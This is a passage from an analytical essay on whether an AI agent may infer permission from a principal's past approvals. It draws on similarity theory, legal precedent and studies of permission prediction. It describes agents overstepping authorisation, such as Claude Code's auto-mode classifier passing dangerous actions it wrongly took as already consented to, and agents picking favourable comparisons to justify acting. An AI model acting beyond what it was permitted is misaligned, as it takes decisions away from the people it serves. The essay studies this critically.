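Goodman applies the argument to actions as well. Someone told to "do that again" could reasonably ask whether to swat another fly or repeat the dance step. The score settles what two performances of a symphony must share, and the theory under test settles what two runs of an experiment must share. Goodman thinks that what counts as repeating an ordinary action depends on our aims and interests.

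He adds that naming the respect in which two things are similar makes the word "similar" redundant, because "similar in being refundable" only means that both orders are refundable. He calls "is similar to" "little more than a blank to be filled". If the manager told the agent which features matter, the agent could apply what she said directly.

### What people's similarity judgements measure

Psychologists can measure something, because people rate likeness fairly consistently. The most influential formula comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, represents objects a and b by their sets of features, A and B, and expresses the similarity of a to b as

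S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A).

The set A ∩ B contains the features that a and b share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights of zero or more. Tversky starts from five assumptions about how people rank pairs by similarity, such as that an extra shared feature makes two things more alike. He proves that any ranking that satisfies all five fits this formula, which he calls the *contrast model*.

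Tversky also tested the idea on twelve vehicles, from a bus to a sled. He had 48 people rate how alike each pair was and another 40 list each vehicle's features. The ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the number of features a pair shared and −0.36 with the number that only one of the two had. Counting features therefore predicted the ratings fairly well once people had chosen which features to count. With 70 seconds per vehicle, they presumably listed features like wheels and engines, not strange combinations like those in the table.

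The formula also allows similarity to depend on the direction of comparison. Of 69 students, 66 preferred to say that North Korea was similar to "Red China" rather than the reverse, and similarity ratings for such pairs were higher when the more prominent country came second. Tversky suggests that people concentrate on the thing they are asked about, so its own features count for more than those of the thing it is compared to (α is larger than β).

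Similarity must also be directional when it is used to extend permission, though for a different reason. Suppose the feature lists contain only risks, such as "non-refundable" and "costs at least $100". A more expensive order then has all the price features of a cheaper one and some extra. If a is the new order, b is an approved one, and θ and β are zero, the formula becomes −αf(A − B). It reaches its maximum, zero, only if the new order has no risk that the approved one lacked, which is the a fortiori comparison.

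If θ is above zero, the formula becomes less safe, because shared features can offset a new risk. If "non-refundable" has a weight of 5, an agent could offset it by listing six trivial shared features worth one point each, such as that both orders were on weekdays, in English and on the same account. Multiplying avoids this. In the simplest such rule, every match multiplies the score by 1 and every mismatch by a fraction, so trivial matches add nothing and one serious mismatch can bring the score close to zero. Somebody still has to choose the fractions. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, report evidence that people combine properties by multiplication when they categorize things.

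They also describe an experiment on context in which Tversky asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% picked Sweden and 36% Hungary. With Norway in place of Poland, 14% picked Sweden and 60% Hungary. Poland presumably led people to compare political systems, and Norway to compare geography. Likewise, if a permission prompt shows a new order beside three past ones, replacing just one of the three could change which of them the new order seems to resemble most.

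Tversky presents his assumptions as a description of how people judge similarity, and contrasts them with the axioms of expected utility theory, which are meant as rules for rational choice. If his model fit the manager's judgments well, it would therefore show which acts she finds alike, but not which acts she has permitted. The model also starts from an existing list of features. *On the similarity of features* argues that people identify features by judging similarity, so nobody can fix the list in advance or apart from context.

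Medin and colleagues reply most directly to Goodman. They accept that similarity is flexible, but argue that the process of comparing two things systematically determines the respects in which they are compared. Someone comparing England with the United States might recall that England plays football in the World Cup, then check whether the United States does too. People also match up the parts of the two things, so they can distinguish a man in a striped shirt and checked trousers from one in a checked shirt and striped trousers. A bare list of patterns would treat their clothes as the same.

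Measuring similarity is harder when the parties to an act have different roles. Suppose the manager approved an email that sent the price list to a customer and the cost sheet to the accountant. A new email sends the cost sheet to the customer and the price list to the accountant. A program that compared only lists of features would find a perfect match, because the documents and recipients are the same. A program that also compared who receives which document would detect that the cost sheet is now going to the customer.

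Medin and colleagues also think Goodman was too quick to call similarity redundant. Two things that match in many respects probably match in others that nobody has checked, so similarity is a useful basis for guessing. For example, it makes sense to avoid an unfamiliar snake that looks like a rattlesnake. Similarity also helps forecast the manager's answer, because an order that matches a dozen approved ones in every recorded respect probably matches them in some unrecorded ones too.

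For permission, however, it matters who makes the comparison. The manager did not compare her 40 approved orders with Z when she approved them, so any respects supplied by the comparison come from whoever makes it later. People compare things differently. Medin and colleagues cite research in which beginners sorted physics problems by surface features while experts sorted them by the principles needed to solve them. They also cite a study in which people judged a snake and a raccoon much more alike when told to think about pets. An agent trying to finish its task may find respects that the manager would not. The agent could ask her to make the comparison, but it could just as easily ask her whether it may place the order.

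Statements of similarity also encourage people to carry properties over from one thing to the other, as Medin and colleagues point out. For example, it is an insult to say that surgeons are like butchers, but a compliment to say that butchers are like surgeons. If an agent describes a purchase as "like the paper order you approved", the manager may assume that the new purchase is refundable too.

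### How far an approval reaches

An engineer might ignore what people find similar and define distance by its effect on the principal's answer. Let h(x) be how acceptable act x is to her, positive if she would allow it and zero or less if she would refuse. Let d(x, y) be the distance between two acts. Suppose acceptability changes by at most K per unit of distance:

|h(x) − h(y)| ≤ K·d(x, y).

If an approved act a has *margin* r, meaning that h(a) = r, then h(x) is at least r − K·d(a, x). This bound is positive for every act x less than r/K from a, so she would allow all of them.

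For example, suppose the manager would pay anything below $75 for a box of paper and approves one at $60. If acceptability is $75 minus the price, and distance is the difference in price, then K is 1 and her margin is $15, so she would also allow a price of $74. If her limit were $61 instead, the margin would be $1. She would approve the $60 box in both cases, so her approval shows that the margin is above zero but not how large it is, and it doesn't establish any radius.

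More approvals don't help. Choose any radius ρ, however small, and let

h(x) = K·(ρ/2 − distance from x to the nearest approved act).

If d behaves like an ordinary distance, this function changes by at most K per unit of distance. It is positive at every approved act and negative at every act at least ρ from all of them. A manager with this function would have approved all 40 orders and still refused every act at least ρ from all of them. The same would be true with 4,000 orders.

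A refusal gives only an upper bound on the margin. If she approves a and refuses b, the margin at a is at most K·d(a, b), because acceptability must fall to zero or below at b. A lower bound requires more information than an approval, such as a remark that she would have paid up to $75. The probable margin from the power law for spending limits depended on an assumption about how common high limits are among managers.

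K is also hard to know. It is obvious for the price of a box of paper, but changing one letter in an email address can send a contract to a stranger. If distance counts changed letters, K has to be very large, which makes the radius too small to use.

People's similarity ratings also make a poor distance because people can compare different pairs in different respects. In an example Tversky takes from William James, Jamaica resembles Cuba because the two are close together, and Cuba resembled Russia politically, but Jamaica and Russia are not alike at all. If a short distance between two acts limited how much their acceptability could differ, two short steps would also limit the difference between the first act and the last, however different they seemed. Ratings can't provide that limit if the respect changes from one pair to the next.

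Even a known radius would show only what the manager would accept if asked, not what she has already permitted.

### Which approved order is nearest

Suppose the agent only looks for the approved order nearest to Z, the $2,500 non-refundable order from B. It measures the distance by adding the difference in price, a penalty if the supplier differs and a penalty if the refund terms differ. The result depends on the units for price and the size of the penalties.

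| How the agent measures distance | $400, refundable, A | $90, non-refundable, A | $50, refundable, B | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every $100 counts as 1, each mismatch as 1 | 23.0 | 25.1 | 25.5 | $400 order |
| As above, but a mismatch in terms counts as 5 | 27.0 | 25.1 | 29.5 | $90 order |
| Every tenfold increase in price counts as 1, each mismatch as 1 | 2.80 | 2.44 | 2.70 | $90 order |
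| As above, but a mismatch in supplier counts as 2 | 3.80 | 3.44 | 2.70 | $50 order |

Each of the three orders is nearest on at least one scale, and every scale is defensible. Dollars suit a manager who must stay within a fixed budget, and ratios suit one who cares how unusual a price is. If she had refused the $90 order instead of approving it, a program that copied her decision on the nearest order would place Z if it used the first or last scale, but reject it if it used either of the two in between.

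Goodman found the same difficulty with sounds, which seem to vary along one simple scale. Middle C is closer in frequency to the D beside it than to the C an octave above, but he thought it was at least an open question which of the two it resembles more.

All four scales are also flawed in that they assign the same penalty for losing the refund whether the order costs $5 or $2,500, although the manager could lose 500 times as much on the larger order.

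### Where the weights could come from

The principal's own purposes are the most natural source for the relevant features and their weights. They determine which differences matter, as a score does for performances of a symphony, and they are hers rather than the agent's. If the manager says she wants to keep the printers running without tying up money, delivery time and refund terms matter but the colour of the packaging doesn't. But purposes are better for choosing features than for weighing them against each other. If only supplier B has toner in stock and B gives no refunds, her two aims conflict, and neither determines how much of a refund she would give up for a day of printing.

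Comparing possible harm can settle some of these trade-offs because it puts price and terms into one unit. Suppose one order in ten is useless, and returning a refundable one costs $5 in postage. The expected loss is then $0.50 on the $400 refundable order, $9 on the $90 non-refundable one and $250 on Z. The loss on Z is about 28 times the largest she has accepted, and this ratio stays the same if one order in twenty is useless. Price and terms combine by multiplication, as they should, and nobody has to choose a penalty. These weights are well justified, because possible loss is much of the reason price and refunds matter to her.

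But acts with the same expected loss can be very different. A $90 non-refundable present for the agent's friend puts no more money at risk than $90 of toner. Some harms, such as colleagues reading a private message, have no obvious price. And a harmless act can still need permission, as with the borrowed bicycle. Estimates of harm are therefore more useful for ruling acts out than for showing that the principal has allowed them.

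Shared convention has a different advantage: both sides can know it, so it counts as evidence on Dougherty's account of consent. People already agree to some extent about similarity. Their ratings match fairly well, though Medin and colleagues suggest less well than one might expect. But conventions reflect what people usually want, so they may not fit an unusual principal, and they don't exist for new kinds of act. Offices may agree on what counts as a small purchase, but probably not on what counts as a small change to a customer database.

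A convention can also be created on purpose. Goodman observes that laboratory scales for comparing sensations tend to shape ordinary judgements as much as they reflect them. Suppose a company tells its managers that approving an order also approves later ones within ten points of it on a published scale, and shows a few examples beside the "approve" button. A manager who understood this and clicked the button would have permitted those orders, even if the scale's weights were arbitrary, because she would know what her click covered. This requires that she read the notice and that nobody change the weights afterwards.

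The agent could instead set the weights from the principal's later decisions, adjusting them until orders she approved scored high and orders she refused scored low. This method uses her own answers, and further answers can correct mistakes. But many sets of weights fit the same record. Goodman makes the same point with a graph, since some curve can be drawn through all the earlier points and any next one. The purchase log is an extreme case because it contains no refusals, so weights that give every possible order a high score fit it perfectly. The agent also chooses which orders to propose, so it may never test the weights on the kinds of order where they are wrong.

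A measure could combine these sources, using purposes to choose the features, harm to set most of the weights, and the manager's later decisions to find errors. But if two orders score the same on harm and she approves one and refuses the other, someone has to decide whether the score was wrong or she was careless. The published scale avoids that question because the manager accepts it beforehand, but that makes it hard to distinguish from a rule.

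### Whether rules can replace similarity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* reports that there is no consensus on whether arguments from precedent have any rational force, and that some theorists deny that analogy in law is a form of reasoning at all. Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin, the best-known sceptics, argue that any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others, so a judge who calls them similar is already relying on some rule or principle about which facts matter. They think the judge can apply a rule if an earlier court laid one down, but is otherwise making an ordinary moral judgement, to which calling the cases similar adds nothing.

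This is Goodman's redundancy argument applied to courts. For agents, it implies that unless the manager has stated a rule, her 40 approvals are only information about her, and an agent that goes beyond them without asking is acting on its own judgement.

In *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer distinguishes two uses of past cases. Reasoning by analogy means picking a helpful case from many candidates to make the best decision now. Precedent requires people to follow an earlier decision even if they disagree with it, and in the clearest cases the earlier question is obviously the same as the present one.

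An agent searching 40 approvals for one that resembles its proposal is doing the first of these. It chooses the comparison, and nothing requires it to choose an unfavourable one. Schauer's clearest cases are like a repeat of the same $60 paper order, which the agent can match to the earlier order without a similarity score.

*Analogy Expertise and Experience*, which Schauer wrote with the psychologist Barbara Spellman, defends analogy against sceptics who regard it as a cover for judges making law. They argue that a lawyer sees a similarity first, but that this perception depends on the lawyer's knowledge, training and experience. In the same way, an office assistant with ten years' service may see at once that toner is like paper and a coffee machine is not, without being able to state the rule. The assistant's perception is reliable because the manager has corrected it for ten years, whereas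 a new agent with 40 approvals and no refusals has had no corrections.

Applying a rule can still require judging similarity. If the manager writes "office supplies under $200 are fine", someone still has to decide whether a $150 coffee machine is an office supply, and people often decide by comparing the item with clear examples. *The role of similarity in categorization* concludes that similarity can at least partly explain many categories. The rule still helps because it limits the dispute to one feature and the manager chose its wording.

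Judges face a version of this problem when they apply earlier decisions. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, a review of Kozel's book on precedent, notes that the value of following past decisions depends on knowing "what is a precedent for what". Kozel relies largely on the distinction between a court's *holding*, the part of a judgment that binds later courts, and its other remarks. Someone who only clicks "approve" does not state a holding that could be applied to later acts.

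In an essay on judges as makers of rules, Sherwin argues that looking for analogies in past cases gives judges a broader view and helps them foresee a rule's consequences, even if reasoning by analogy is not otherwise defensible. An agent can use its record the same way. If it looked through the 40 orders before proposing Z, it could notice that every approved order above $90 was refundable, and tell the manager so when asking for approval.

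## Predicting approval from past approvals, and when to ask

A program can forecast what someone will approve without a settled definition of similarity. It can compare acts in any way that works, and researchers can check its forecasts against people's actual answers. Several groups have built such programs for software agents, and the programs' error rates show how much trouble the reference-class problem causes in practice.

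### Learning from a person's answers and from other people's

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked roughly 200 people in the United States to imagine they were training a personal assistant to share their data with other programs. For example, a tax program might request a Social Security number to fetch last year's filing. Each person answered 20 questions about such requests, choosing for each item of data among "always share", "share, but ask me next time", "don't share, but ask me next time" and "never share".

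The researchers then predicted some of each person's answers from the rest, using two methods. One was *collaborative filtering*, which online shops use to recommend products. It finds people who have given similar answers so far and predicts that they will keep agreeing. For the other, the researchers gave a language model the person's earlier answers, age group, education and attitudes to privacy and AI, and had it predict the next answer and rate its own confidence. In a combined version, they also gave the language model the most confident predictions from collaborative filtering.

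The combined version predicted 85.1% of answers correctly, against 84.4% for the language model alone and 83.3% for collaborative filtering alone. But 69% of the answers in the test were grants, so always predicting "yes" would have been right that often.

| Earlier questions available for each person | Answers predicted correctly | Refusals predicted as grants | Grants predicted as refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
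| None | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 4 to 16 | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

A person's age, education and opinions were of little use by themselves for predicting approval. Adding one to four earlier questions improved predictions by about 11 points. Even with the full history, more than one in seven refusals were wrongly predicted as grants.

Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the researchers used only the predictions that the model marked as high confidence. These covered 25.9% of requests and left the person to decide the rest. They were probably largely requests on which most people agree. The variation in answers that Wu and colleagues report for music listening history is so small that about 98% of people must have given the same answer, while people split almost evenly on account credentials and employment details.

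People disagreed more about sharing most kinds of sensitive data. The model predicted only 59% of the answers about payment details correctly, and it predicted a refusal for 87.5% of the people who would have shared them. Medical test results were an exception, with about 94% agreement, perhaps because health apps were asking for them.

The test was also easier than real use because it counted only the "always" and "never" answers. On average, people told the assistant to ask again next time for about 55% of requests, and these likely include the cases where people were least sure.

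### When the history comes from the wrong class

The model's accuracy varied widely between participants, which the averages don't show. It was above 90% for about a third of them, but averaged 69.7% for the fifth with the lowest accuracy. For one person it was 49%, about as good as tossing a coin.

This person generally shared data about smart-home devices, travel and health but refused to share it for social, financial and shopping purposes. Wu and colleagues suspect that a history drawn mostly from the first group led the model to expect approvals in the second, and that a history drawn mostly from the second led it to expect refusals in the first. If they are right, the model treated all of the person's answers as one reference class when there were two. Predicting financial decisions from only the financial answers would avoid this mistake, but 20 questions spread evenly over eight areas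 would leave only two or three for each.

Even a single area can be too broad for predicting approval. In finance, people whose answers varied often refused to share bank account numbers but shared their savings goals. In travel, people chose "always share" for 44% of requests involving a calendar and 18% of those involving a cloud drive. The drive requests were all for documents such as passport scans, so "travel data" was a poor description of what people had agreed to share.

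In unfamiliar areas, the model did not always err towards permission. Across all participants, it was too strict in finance, where it predicted refusals for 28.3% of the requests that people had granted. It was most lenient about social data, where it predicted approval for 23.3% of the requests that people had refused.

An agent could be more careful with people who are hard to predict if it could identify them early. The best-predicted and worst-predicted fifths of people did not differ significantly in their stated trust in AI, their concern about privacy or how often they used AI. The worst-predicted people had somewhat shorter histories and tended to give more varied answers, but an agent can see that variety only after someone has answered questions in several areas.

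### Stated preferences and changed minds

A new user has no history but can describe what they want. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, asked 307 smartphone users in Britain and the United States to write a short statement of their attitudes to sharing data. The users then made 14,682 decisions about whether apps could use resources such as their camera, location and contacts. Language models decided the same requests, with and without each person's statement.

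GPT-4o, one of the models, agreed with 66.5% of the individual decisions without the statements and 70.4% with them. The effect varied greatly from person to person, and for some people the statement lowered agreement, by as much as 33 points. With the statement, agreement ranged from 22% to 100%. The general version of GPT-4o had matched the majority's choice on 80% of the tasks, so it was much better at predicting what most people would do than what a particular person would do.

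The researchers then showed people some of the model's decisions and its reasons. In 611 cases, the person had allowed something that the model refused, or the reverse. In these cases, people now sided with the model 49% of the time and against it 42% of the time, and were unsure in the rest. They accepted its decision more often when it had been stricter than they were (about 60%) than when it had been more lenient (27%).

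The explanation may have pointed out something they had missed, or it may merely have persuaded them. Either way, they changed many of their original answers after a few lines of explanation, and a model that predicted the original answers perfectly would have copied the mistakes. Predicting from past approvals has the same weakness. When participants in the study by Wu and colleagues wrongly believed that a task required a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time.

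Groschupp and colleagues also give a reason for caution about confidence scores. GPT-4o tended to be more confident when more people had made the same choice (a correlation of 0.51), but GPT-4.1, a later model, showed no such relationship. The researchers measured confidence from the probabilities each model gave its answers, whereas Wu and colleagues' model rated its own confidence, so the two studies are not directly comparable. Still, an agent that asks only when its model is unsure needs to check that the model's confidence is informative.

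### Learning from corrections

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts as the developer answers its questions. A separate program scores each change that Hedwig proposes on 13 features, including the size of the change, how much else it could affect, whether it involves security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar changes. The program combines the features into a score between 0 and 1 and adjusts their weights after every decision.

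Hedwig silently makes changes that score above 0.90. Below 0.20, it stops and asks. Between the two, it makes the change but lists it for the developer to inspect afterwards. Developers can also set fixed limits that no number of approvals overrides, such as never writing to a certain folder.

Hedwig therefore uses a similarity score whose weights it learns from the principal's own decisions, separately for each project. Approvals of changes to one file mainly make it ask less often about that file. This helps keep approvals in one area from counting in another, although a new project starts with weights the designers chose.

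There is little evidence that it works. Shukla and colleagues invented two developers, one cautious and one permissive, and trained Hedwig on 20 made-up decisions from each. Hedwig then made 11 changes to a small program, and another language model judged which ones each developer would want to see. For the cautious developer, the judge picked four. Hedwig asked about all four and two others, while Claude Code, which was given written instructions instead of past decisions, asked about only two of the four. For the permissive developer, the judge picked none, but Hedwig asked four times and Claude Code did not ask. Shukla and colleagues ran each test only once, without real developers.

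The learned weights are hard to interpret. The weight on risky types of change rose for the cautious developer and fell for the permissive one. According to the paper's explanation of its table, a rise pushes towards automatic approval, which would mean Hedwig had learned the opposite of what each developer wanted. Elsewhere, the paper treats a rise as a penalty on such changes, so the explanation may have the sign backwards. A developer who looked up these weights to see what the agent had learned would have the same difficulty.

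Hedwig estimates whether the developer would approve. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode judges whether the user authorised the action, which is closer to the question of permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted and that Anthropic employees had refused or flagged afterwards.

The classifier let through 17% of the dangerous actions, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user's earlier consent covered the action. In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change but had not mentioned overwriting the shared history. In another, the user had approved a similar action once before. Better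 detection of danger would not have prevented these mistakes.

### When to act without asking

All of these forecasts leave some chance that the principal would refuse. Whether that chance is acceptable depends on what a wrong guess would cost her. Let p be the chance that she would refuse, L her loss if the agent does something she would have refused, and c the cost of asking. An agent that doesn't ask costs her pL on average, and one that asks costs her c every time. It should therefore act without asking only if

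pL < c, which means p < c/L.

The table assumes that asking costs $2. Its last column uses Carter and Woolson's formula to calculate how many consecutive approvals would lower the upper bound on the refusal rate to the tolerable chance.

| Loss if she would have refused | Tolerable chance of refusal | Approvals in a row needed |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 40% | 6 |
| $40 | 5% | 59 |
| $400 | 0.5% | 598 |
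| $2,500 | 0.08% | 3,744 |

The ceiling is a more cautious estimate than Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes every refusal rate is equally likely at the start and gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of a refusal after n approvals. By this rule, 18 approvals are enough for the $40 loss and 1,248 for the $2,500 one. With either estimate, only approvals of acts like the new one count.

The rule also implies that a new act has to be closer to the approved ones when more is at stake. Suppose again that managers' spending limits follow the power law with an exponent of 1, that the manager has separate limits for refundable and non-refundable orders from supplier A, and that only the price differs. If m is the largest amount she has approved, the chance she would refuse a larger amount M is 1 − m/M.

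Her largest refundable order from A was $400. If returning an unwanted order costs $5 in postage, the agent can accept a 40% chance of refusal before the expected loss reaches $2, the cost of asking. It could therefore spend up to about $666 without asking, two thirds more than she has approved. Her largest non-refundable order was $90. If an unwanted order is worth nothing to her, she would lose the whole price M, so the expected loss is (1 − 90/M) × M = M − 90. This stays below $2 only up to $92.

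The cost of asking is easy to misjudge. Yan's participants spent about nine seconds on each prompt that their "ask" rules produced, which is worth about 13 cents at $50 an hour. At that cost, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a $40 loss exceeds 0.3%, rather than 5%, so it should ask about nearly everything. The $2 figure makes sense only if interrupting someone costs far more than the time spent reading the question, or if the work has to wait for an answer.

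Asking is also worth less if the principal has begun to approve out of fatigue. If she notices only a share q of the acts she would want to refuse, asking still leaves an average loss of (1 − q)pL, on top of the burden c of asking. Not asking is then better when p < c/(qL), so if she catches half of those acts, the tolerable chance of a wrong guess doubles. But the loss from a wrong guess is as large as before, so her fatigue is a better reason to ask fewer, clearer questions than to take more risks with large sums.

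When the combined model of Wu and colleagues predicted a grant, it was wrong about 7% of the time. Under the rule, if asking costs $2, acting on such a prediction makes sense when a mistake would cost less than about $28. The limit is the same for the office's 40 approvals, because their ceiling is also about 7%. For the best-predicted fifth of people in the study, 2% of predicted grants were wrong, so the limit would be $100. For the worst-predicted fifth, it would be about $6.50.

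These limits also depend on which requests the agent makes. People in the test granted 69% of requests. If an agent made more doubtful requests, half of which the person would refuse, the same error rates would make about 15% of its predicted grants wrong, and the limit would fall to $13.

Hedwig's cutoffs are hard to reconcile with the rule. If its score were the chance of approval, a change scoring just above 0.20 would go ahead with an almost 80% chance that the developer would have refused it. When asking costs $2, that is reasonable only if the mistake costs less than about $2.50. Shukla and colleagues do not claim that the score is a probability, and the developer can inspect such changes afterwards. But Hedwig applies the same cutoffs to every change and does not yet account for reversibility, which largely determines how much a mistake would cost. Shukla and colleagues do argue that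 failing to ask is worse than asking unnecessarily, which takes about two seconds of the developer's time.

None of these systems comes close to the 0.08% error rate needed for the $2,500 order, and a few hundred test cases would be too few to confirm it if one did. The estimate of p also assumes that the forecast used the right reference class. If there is a 1% chance that it used the wrong one and that the manager would refuse, p is at least 1%, however good the record looks. With p at 1%, an agent should ask whenever a mistake could cost more than $200.

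### Whether an accurate forecast is permission

Under this rule, an agent that could predict the principal's every answer perfectly would never ask. It would do everything she would have approved and nothing she would have refused, but she would have decided none of it. That seems to leave out part of what permission is for.

Yan distinguishes what a user prefers from what the user has authorized ("user preference is not task authorization"), and his results suggest a further problem with relying on a predicted answer. Before the simulated day, his participants answered questions about two examples in each category, such as two ways of spending money. In the group that later wrote rules, people answered the two examples differently in 66 of 140 cases. The assistant later asked about 56 actions that went beyond the task and to which they had said "never", and they approved 24.

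What someone would say can therefore depend on when the question comes and what comes with it. The people who changed their minds in the smartphone study had read an explanation first. A forecast has to pick one of these possible conversations, perhaps the one most likely to produce a yes. When the principal actually answers, there is only one conversation, and she can ask for more detail before it ends. (People may also answer carelessly, as Salerno and colleagues warn about repeated approvals, but then a forecast based on those answers is no better.)

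Someone can also be easy to predict and still want to decide. In the study of data sharing, people who answered "share, but ask me next time" agreed to the request but kept the next decision for themselves. A model could learn that they always say yes, but sharing their data without asking would ignore the second half of their answer.

In agency law, an agent's actual authority depends on what it reasonably believes the principal wishes, and that belief has to rest on the principal's own words and conduct. Collaborative filtering predicts from strangers' choices, so agency law doesn't answer the objection even if the forecasts are right 99 times in 100. If an assistant shares a manager's staff list because people with similar answers shared theirs, the manager has done nothing to permit it.

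A forecaster could leave those choices out. In the data-sharing study, doing so lowered overall accuracy by less than one point, but accuracy on the confident predictions fell from 94.4% to about 90%, and those predictions covered fewer requests. The agent would still need reason to believe that the principal wants it to act without asking, not merely that she would say yes.

A stronger reply is that a principal can agree in advance to let an agent act on its forecasts. A developer who installs Hedwig, knows how its score works and leaves it on has arguably given this permission. But the weights are updated after every decision, which alters the set of changes that can go ahead without the developer choosing the new set. Fixed limits help because the learned score cannot override them. Hedwig also shows its current cutoffs and lets the developer withdraw trust from one kind of change, after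 which it asks about every change of that kind regardless of past approvals.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found that few of them let users edit or revoke permissions they had already given, although most of the five commercial agents it examined did. If a principal agrees to let an agent act on forecasts of approval and can't withdraw that agreement, the agent could keep doing so long after the principal has stopped wanting it to.

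For reversible acts, Yan suggests a short countdown before the action runs, during which the user can cancel it. Like the advance notice of a changed payment under American law, this treats silence as consent, so it protects only someone who is watching. It would suit a refundable paper order placed while the manager is at her desk, but not one the agent places overnight.

Yan's other suggestion largely avoids the objection, because the permission would come from the user's answer and the forecast would only determine which question to ask. The system looks for a pattern in repeated approvals and proposes a narrow rule, which the user can accept or reject. If someone has often approved messages to one colleague, for example, the system could offer to allow messages to that colleague and keep asking about everyone else. Yan did not test this, and people might accept proposed rules as carelessly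 as they approve single actions.

In the office, the agent could ask, "May I place refundable paper orders from A, up to $60 each and $200 a month, without checking with you?" If the manager says yes, she has chosen the description herself, and the agent no longer needs to predict whether she would approve those orders. If she says no, the agent learns that she wants to see each one, which it could not have learned from any number of approvals.
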